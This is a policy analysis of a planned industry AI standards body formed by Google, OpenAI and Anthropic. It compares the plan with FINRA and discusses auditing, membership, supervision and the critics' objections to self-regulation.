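李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set the qualifications that independent auditors need. It would also turn the laboratories' existing promises into specific practices, which could be useful because such promises are often too vague to check. Wang and colleagues, for example, had to write 30 indicators of their own to score the White House commitments.

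The working group has not decided whether the Standards Authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members doubt that it has the resources to keep up. CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. Its director resigned in July after about three months, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026).

Testing would be expensive. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the pay of a top AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, the Forum's entire revenue for fiscal 2025 would have paid for three such engineers.

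Setting auditors' qualifications costs much less but could matter as much. If the Standards Authority required the size and insurance of a big accounting firm, small specialists such as METR might not qualify. If it required very little, a developer could pick an undemanding auditor and still call the audit certified. The working group has considered Beth Barnes, METR's founder, as a scientific adviser. METR cannot join the Forum, but its founder might help write the rules for auditors like METR, which would bring in expertise but create a conflict of interest. 李 cautions that the group had not yet contacted everyone on its list.

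Google's June 2026 white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, suggests how the audits might work. Each year, an auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would then go confidentially to the regulatory body.

If a developer's framework had promised a biological test and the developer skipped it, such an auditor could well discover this, but the public would not be told. Google proposed this secrecy for a body that a federal agency could overrule. Without the agency, the auditor's report would go only to an organisation that the audited companies had founded.

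### Why three Forum members want a second body

The three companies originally wanted the government involved. Google's white paper proposed an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision, and *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind chief executive Hassabis, made a similar proposal in July. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had started from other approaches. The host of a Lawfare podcast likened Anthropic's to the Federal Aviation Administration and OpenAI's to nuclear governance. But according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), all three wanted outside testing and a body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

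The Trump administration was interested at first. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a self-regulatory body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, while Stan mentions a lack of support inside the administration. Both may have contributed. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

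This explains why the companies are going ahead without the government, but not why they need another organisation. They have not given their reasons publicly, though the Frontier Model Forum would not be well suited to the work. None of its three mandates involves certifying anyone, and it would need a far larger budget to run tests.

Meta's seat on the Forum's board is another likely obstacle. Since Zuckerberg opposed the federal version, Meta's director might well oppose giving the Forum similar powers. Three willing companies can set up a new body without asking the other three. Microsoft might have agreed, because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's idea, but the reports do not name Microsoft as a founder.

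A person who had worked with the Forum gave The Information a less flattering explanation, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem. The Forum's history gives this view some support, since its founders promised an advisory board that apparently never met.

### Rules for companies that did not write them

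The founders have not decided who may join the Standards Authority. According to 李, it would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be in the first round, but their models could come under the standards later if they pass the capability threshold.

Meta's presence on that list is odd, because the Forum admitted it as a frontier developer in 2024. The founders may be using a narrower definition than the Forum's 12-month test. The reports also predate Muse Wonder, so Meta may no longer be below the threshold.

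A company that starts below the threshold avoids the cost of early evaluations, but it may miss the period when the founders write the rules. Suppose that Mistral's models are below the threshold in 2027, and that the founders spend the year writing a rule that developers must correct serious faults after release. Hassabis's essay includes a duty of roughly this kind. A closed developer can meet it by updating the model on its own servers. In 2028 a new Mistral model passes the threshold. Mistral can publish a corrected version, but it can't replace the copies that people have already downloaded. Mistral would have raised this problem in 2027 if it had helped write the rule, but now it has to persuade the founders to change a rule that suits them.

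信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* reports that the standards would be voluntary, so Mistral could refuse to comply. But customers or insurers might insist on compliance, and Hassabis wanted passing the tests to become a condition of release in the United States once they had proved reliable.

The Standards Authority could not impose that condition on its own because, as Thomas explains, American constitutional law requires the government to approve a private body's rules before they take effect as law. But the founders could still write the text that the government later approves. Thomas uses this to encourage companies to start early, since those that take part would gain a "first-mover advantage" in setting norms that would probably survive official recognition. A company that is left out has good reason to fear that advantage.

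Hassabis's version gave outsiders some protection. Any organisation could qualify as a "Frontier Lab" by building a good enough model, and the board would include representatives of open-source developers. One of these representatives could have raised Mistral's objection before the rule was final. It is unclear whether the September plan keeps their seats.

Thomas accepts that some companies would have to follow rules without voting on them. In his design, foreign developers would have no votes or board seats, and companies deploying open-weight models would answer directly to a government supervisor. He points out that foreign companies already list their shares on American stock exchanges under rules they did not write. He also argues that foreign staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests.

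The comparison with stock exchanges is reasonable for a system that Congress has created and a public agency can overrule. Three companies acting on their own do not have the same claim to Mistral's obedience. The argument about clearances only supports keeping foreign companies away from tests involving weapons, since they could vote on a rule about incident reporting without seeing any secrets.

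### How the plan compares with FINRA

The founders are modeling the planned authority on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The table compares Thomas's and Kahn's descriptions of FINRA with what is known of the plan.

| Feature | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Undecided, with voluntary standards |
| Supervision | The SEC can cancel, add to or delete its rules | No government supervisor |
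| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from industry | Undecided |
| Discipline | Can fine and expel firms | Enforcement powers not specified |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | No procedure announced |
| Funding | Industry | Industry |

The only feature the two clearly share is the source of their money.

FINRA can enforce its penalties because membership is compulsory, so a firm cannot resign to avoid a fine and go on trading. A developer that disliked a finding by the Standards Authority could presumably leave, as X left the counter-terrorism forum, and continue selling its models.

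Supervision affects the rules as well as the penalties. Thomas argues that a self-regulator without outside pressure serves its members best by writing only the minimum. Brokers know that the SEC can write a rule itself if FINRA's is too weak, so they have a reason to propose a serious one. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the Standards Authority has no equivalent overseer.

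FINRA's industry governors need the votes of at least two public governors for a majority. FINRA counts governors as independent only if they have no material business relationship with a member from the industry. If each of the three founders took one seat at the Standards Authority, five independent directors would match FINRA's margin of two. The founders could arrange this without legislation and without admitting another company.

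Discipline would be especially difficult with so few members. If only the founders voted, Google and Anthropic would have to judge OpenAI, with the usual mixed motives of competitors. A right of appeal would protect OpenAI from unfair treatment but would not correct leniency, because a company that is treated leniently does not appeal. Thomas would let the supervisor enforce the rules directly and penalise the self-regulator if it neglects its duty.

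Even FINRA, with a public majority and a federal supervisor, has a mixed record. Kahn reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it may have an interest in finding fault, but Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, also said that the fines were too low and that some larger brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA's safeguards therefore do not guarantee strictness, and the Standards Authority would start with weaker ones.

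### Another six companies

On September 29, 2026, five days after The Information's report, the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Austin describes it as a voluntary agreement to self-regulate, which its text calls "morally binding". *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) names six companies that have agreed to carry it out, which are not the same six as the Forum's.

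| Company | Forum | White House accord | Planning the Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| SpaceX | No | Yes | No |

Unlike the Forum, the accord covers SpaceX, whose xAI develops Grok and got an F on the safety index, and Nvidia, whose models might not pass the Forum's capability test. But it leaves out Amazon, a Forum member and the developer of Ergo. Which list someone prefers would therefore depend on whether they worry more about Grok or Ergo. Neither list includes Mistral, Cohere or any Chinese developer.

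Meta and Nvidia signed, although their chief executives had opposed the federal plan. The companies probably found a voluntary promise easier to accept than a regulator. This is another example of the trade-off between strict and loose groups, since the accord brought in two reluctant companies by requiring less of them.

The six signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. If the Standards Authority opens in early 2027, these companies will have chosen their auditors before it sets the qualifications for auditors. The three founders would then have an incentive to write qualifications that their own auditors already meet.

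The accord may also affect how far the companies can cooperate without antitrust risk. According to Austin, it gives federal approval for regular meetings to set safety standards, which looks like a soft waiver of antitrust law. But the next morning, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission revealed that his agency was investigating several signatories. Austin suspects that the administration could tolerate the cooperation it likes and threaten antitrust action against the rest. Because the accord is not a statute, it presumably would not stop an excluded competitor from suing.

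A joint slowdown would be even riskier. In September President Trump threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against AI companies that tried to slow development. Hassabis wanted the standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough, but the reported functions of the Standards Authority do not include this.

### Who should have a seat

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. He was making the antimonopoly critique as the head of a company that might have to compete under the rules. Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome, but so do the authority's founders. Giving smaller developers a vote would answer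 much of his complaint.

A vote would not satisfy Huang, whose company also publishes open-weight models. He said that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science", so he objects to the reason for having such a body at all.

The proposal's best-known defenders spoke in July, when it still included federal supervision. Besides Nadella, they included Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box. Elon Musk called the idea "a good starting point for discussions", and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thought it better than direct government regulation. Of these statements, only Sacks's might amount to support for a body without a supervisor.

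Critics of the July version now have more to object to. Gartner analyst Nader Henein said then that self-regulation was not viable and would create conflicts of interest. Nick Clegg, who welcomed Meta's entry into the Forum in 2024, has since joined Bill Gates in criticising self-policing by AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but wanted independent audits and a clear plan for making the rules mandatory. The Standards Authority might help with the audits, but it has no public plan for making the rules mandatory.

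There is still a reasonable case for going ahead. Congress is not close to creating a regulator, and a common format for incident reports would be useful even if only three companies adopted it. They could start on the format without claiming any authority over Mistral or Cohere.

Austin wants any governance body to be representative, transparent and accountable, and cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The poll is good evidence that people want someone independent to set standards, but not that they want public representatives on a board. Austin has to defend that second claim on democratic grounds.

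Existing proposals give the public only a small part. Hassabis would add technical experts and open-source representatives to the board, and Google would add independent directors, but neither reserves a seat for civil society. Thomas goes further by recommending an independent majority. He suggests that a committee including civil-society representatives could choose the first independent governors. Later candidates would need the support of majorities of both the industry and the independent governors. This would help keep out people whom the industry does not respect, but it would also let companies reject the virologist for criticising their biosafety thresholds.

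The founders could create public seats most easily before the launch, when no one has a vote to give up. The companies in the counter-terrorism forum already have votes and have been slow to share them.
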